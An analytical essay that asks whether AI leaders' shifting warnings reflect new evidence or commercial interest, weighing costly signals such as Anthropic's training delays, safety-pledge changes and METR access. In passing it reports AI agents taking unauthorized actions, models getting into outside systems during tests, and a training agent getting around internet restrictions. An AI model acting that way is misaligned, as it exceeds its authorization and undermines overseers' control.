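In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) describe asking shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour as an outsider would, by picking a cause that sounds plausible.

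A chief executive who spends weeks discussing a slowdown with colleagues probably understands his reasons better than someone choosing stockings. The comparison fits changes in tone better, because few people deliberate over how often to mention extinction. A leader who drifted towards talking about cures may not know why. Altman's account of why he asked for a slowdown therefore deserves more trust than any account he might give of why he sounded calm in 2024.

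The sociologist C. Wright Mills (1940), in *Situated Actions and Vocabularies of Motive*, treated a stated motive as an answer to a question that somebody has asked or might ask, and was less interested in what goes on inside people's heads. He thought people learn which answers their audience will accept. Those who give such answers needn't be lying, because someone who expects to have to justify himself may choose an act he can defend, and the acceptable reason then becomes part of the real one.

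In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave investors and the public different reasons for postponing pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, it told investors in October that it wanted better protection against theft of its intellectual property and of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. On 30 November Amodei told the public that the delay was for security and better alignment. Both explanations can be true, but only the public one went beyond protecting the company's assets to include making AI safer.

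### What makes an act convincing

Outsiders can learn more from what a company gave up. A costly signal is an act that supports a claim because someone who did not believe the claim would have to give up a lot to do it. The idea owes a lot to the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which is mainly about education. Employers can't see how able an applicant is. If studying is easier for able people, many of them will get a degree and most others won't, so a degree can identify able workers even if it taught them nothing useful. A sacrifice supports a claim only if it is greater for people who would be faking.

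An AI company that delays a model by six weeks loses revenue. If it fears a catastrophe, it also values the delay for making one less likely, so it is more likely to delay than a company without that fear. This reasoning fails if the delay benefits the company in some other way, or if the company would have had to wait anyway.

In his November essay, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says rivals then become much more interested in that practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this the "Race to the Top". But the better this works, the less we can infer about its leaders' beliefs from Anthropic's safety measures, because a company whose leaders didn't fear catastrophe would want the recruits and customers too.

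A company's sacrifice can show that its leader takes the danger seriously, but it also can't show what changed his mind, because he may have taken the danger seriously for ten years.

### What Anthropic promised and what it gave up

Anthropic made its most famous sacrifice before any of the changes in tone. In the summer of 2022, Amodei decided not to release the first Claude, which was finished, partly because he was afraid of starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars and that many people in AI safety took it as a signal of commitment. They may have given it too much weight, because a sacrifice shows commitment only as far as the company expects to lose by it, and in 2022 hardly anyone knew how much a chatbot would be worth. TIME does say Amodei knew a release could bring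 "fame and fortune".

Promises about the future are easier to make, because a company gives something up only if it keeps them once doing so becomes difficult. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety precautions by the time its models reached the third. It released a third-level model in May 2025 without having defined the fourth level in all the detail it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that it had revised its system in 2024.

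Anthropic made a much bigger change in February 2026, about a month after Amodei told humanity to wake up. It had promised to delay models that could pose a catastrophic risk. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* quotes the new version, under which the company would delay them only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

Dropping the pledge probably lost Anthropic some trust, but keeping it could have been enormously expensive. No law or accident forced the change, though competition was plainly a large part of the reason. The new policy matched what Amodei wrote in January, when he called even substantially slowing AI untenable. So he was consistent about policy, but his warnings were getting louder while his company promised to give up less.

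Anthropic was already holding back a model at the time. In October, Amodei said that the company had had its Mythos-class models since February, but that only a small group of cyber-defence partners could use them until June. He thought the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). No law required the wait. But in April, Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether talk of danger was a cover for a shortage of computing power. A company that can't serve a huge model to everyone loses less by keeping it private, and outsiders don't have the figures to rule out this explanation.

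Replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. Calvin had his own list of nine Anthropic decisions, including huge computing deals and changes to safety promises, according to the Chinese site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). He suggested that if OpenAI had done the same, Anthropic's staff would have called it proof of greed. Imagining the other company making the same decision is a good test, and it should apply to sacrifices too. Anyone who credits Anthropic for withholding Mythos should give OpenAI similar credit when it withholds a model.

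Anthropic responded most directly to events that summer, when it paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, one of which involved Claude Mythos 5 taking unauthorized actions, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that its product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before it could resume feature development. Anthropic made these changes before Amodei published his September essay asking other companies to change their behaviour.

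### The six-week delay

In September, as Infobae complained, Anthropic had committed only to being watched. It kept that promise. It gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and access close to that of its own risk teams, and gave up the right to block what they publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can still ask them to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data, but METR can then say publicly whether it thought the removal was justified. The arrangement costs Anthropic little money but takes away a good deal of its control, and no law required it.

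The delay Amodei announced on 30 November went further, because rivals hadn't agreed to do the same. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, at least six weeks later. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had caused this and that the company would wait longer if it needed to. Small-scale internal research continued. Over the previous few months, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, and it was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

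Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so falling behind would soon hurt its revenue.

But a late start to one training run was unlikely to leave Anthropic short of products. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found three unreleased models whose training had finished between July and October. The company launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

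According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse. This may have hurt its business sooner, because a finished model brings in no sales until it is released.

Outsiders mostly have to take Anthropic's word for the delay. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its precautions are good enough. The newsletter also complains that Anthropic disclosed the delay in its prospectus as a business risk, then presented it as safety leadership once its shares were trading. But even this critic believes Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences.

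The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. Index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, but it isn't a sign that they thought the delay was expensive.

Security problems may also have left Anthropic with less choice than Amodei suggests. Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus that four of its models had got into real outside systems during tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Any company would want to stop thieves from copying its most valuable asset, whatever it thought about extinction. Time spent on alignment would therefore be better evidence of fear than time spent on security, but nobody outside the company knows how it divided the weeks of delay.

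Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve later ones is an even smaller sacrifice. Work on safety is exempt, and the company decides what counts as safety. The wait is also less than a quarter of the 60 days that Amodei wants as the shortest wait required by law. He describes Anthropic's wait as an experiment, and that seems accurate.

Zvi Mowshowitz had taken the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not pace the frontier on its own, and thought it played down the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The delay suggests that Anthropic was willing to do at least a little on its own. He later judged that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that requires a sacrifice, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act by pressures that aren't obvious (Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second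 Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The record since 2022 supports all three claims.

### A reason that outsiders could check

On 5 November, METR published some independent evidence on Amodei's claim of "drastically faster" progress, after 11 weeks of studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It also estimated that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI doing AI research, according to Freedom Bunker.

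By a rough calculation, AI alone would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9). That fits Anthropic's September finding that AI had not yet doubled its pace. It also means Amodei was describing a real speedup, though "drastically" is a strong word for it.

The result surprised some people who follow the subject closely. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Amodei could see internal results that they couldn't, so he may well have learned something in 2026 that would have changed other well-informed people's minds too.

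The dates match less well, because METR measured from October 2025 and Amodei wrote that the change came "roughly this summer". In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. That points to a change around the summer, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. Anthropic also redacted much of METR's report. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that this made the work harder to check, and said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

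METR's findings support Amodei's stated reason, but they also make his company look bad because Anthropic was speeding up while he asked everyone to slow down. A critic can call that hypocrisy, though Amodei can answer that the speed was what alarmed him, and that work on a model that finished training in October may have begun before he wrote his essay. The models Anthropic starts training after the essay will be a fairer test.

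### OpenAI's pauses and Google's releases

OpenAI was the first to reveal a pause. It announced on 18 August that after the break-in it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. It still began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the pause probably did it little harm with customers. In late September it paused more work after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access.

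The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do. This was probably the most expensive of OpenAI's decisions, because the company gave up sales of a new product that was close to release.

Incidents or bad test results prompted each of these decisions, so they are rather weak evidence that the leaders fear catastrophe. Business customers don't want a model that exceeds its authority, and a company with no fear of catastrophe might have shelved it too. But the same facts support Altman's account that the break-in made him rethink, because OpenAI changed course within weeks. It kept competing, though, and Freedom Bunker reports that it unveiled GPT-6 Sol on 22 September, minutes after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5.

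Google has made no comparable public sacrifice. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, whose coverage is openly hostile to Amodei's proposals. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", the process Amodei most wanted to slow down.

This counts against Hassabis, but less than it seems to. He had promised nothing when he backed Amodei's essay, and by then Kavukcuoglu was running Google DeepMind day to day. Companies also finish training models well before they release them, so a decision to slow down in September might not affect releases for months. The same applies to Anthropic, which launched Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. Mowshowitz mentions that one Google model, Argon, was still being evaluated in late October, which at least resembles the testing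 before release that Hassabis had proposed. Even so, Hassabis has done much less than Altman or Amodei to back up his words.

### What they said in private

Companies choose what to announce, so private records might be more revealing. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some of Altman's early emails public. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman told Musk that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement" for the laboratory they were planning.

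These emails match the alarm in Altman's blog posts of the same year, when he had no AI product to sell. They also show that he wanted to beat Google. But Musk was already worried about AI and Altman wanted his help, so Altman had a reason to stress safety even in private, whatever he thought. The emails also can't explain why he sounded calmer in 2024, because he wrote them nine years earlier.

Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic had been pitching a draft bill in Congress. Under the leaked draft, as TechTrenches describes it, only the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state rules. Six weeks later, Amodei wanted officials to be able to block the training and internal use of dangerous models as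 well as their release, and he wanted states to be free to go further in most areas.

Anthropic had asked for less in private than its leader later asked for in public. Criticism may have changed its position, since soon after the report an Anthropic policy lead promised to revise the language on state laws. Or its staff may have asked for what they thought Congress would pass, which is Amodei's explanation for the company's modest requests in earlier years. Neither possibility implies that Amodei secretly thought the danger wasn't real. But a company that mainly wanted to avoid stricter state laws could have written much the same bill.

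Anthropic's prospectus was public, but it is also a useful check because misleading investors carries legal risk. Anthropic warned investors that new models might develop too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News. Amodei expressed much the same worry in September, in more vivid language.

### How much should a louder warning count?

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a leader is 80% likely to speak more loudly if he has seen new evidence of danger, and 30% likely if he is acting from commercial interest. Louder talk is then about 2.7 times as likely under the first explanation as under the second. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now think there is about a 73% chance that new evidence is the explanation.

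If commercial interest would instead make him 70% likely to speak loudly, the message favours new evidence by only 80 to 70, or about 1.1 to 1. The same person should then put the chance of new evidence at about 53%, having learned almost nothing from the warning. A listener learns less from a leader's warning when his company can profit more from sounding worried.

The same arithmetic applies to acts. If sincere fear makes an unprompted delay 30% likely and commercial interest makes it 10% likely, the delay favours fear as the explanation by 3 to 1, even though most frightened companies wouldn't have delayed. So a rare act can be better evidence than a common warning. These ratios compare the motives as if a leader could have only one, but he may have both.

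The table compares the five explanations with five apparent shifts. An explanation fits if it would lead us to expect the shift, and doesn't fit if the known facts count against it. It is silent if it predicts nothing in particular, or if the facts would look much the same if it were false.

Some of these entries were hard to judge. Altman first sounded calmer in January 2024, before policymakers in Washington lost interest in the danger, so the political explanation doesn't fit that shift well. Hassabis may hardly have changed how he talked about the danger in 2025. For September 2026, the commercial entry refers to the companies' different plans for selling shares. Customers' worries about rogue agents would fit better, but those worries came from the same incidents that the leaders cited as evidence.

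| Shift | New evidence | Adaptation | Framing | Political | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman calmer in 2024 | Silent | Fits | Silent | Does not fit | Fits |
| Amodei on benefits in 2024 | Does not fit | Silent | Fits | Silent | Silent |
| Hassabis on benefits in 2025 | Silent | Silent | Fits | Does not fit | Silent |
| Amodei louder by mid-2026 | Fits | Does not fit | Silent | Does not fit | Silent |
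| All three back slower development in September 2026 | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit |
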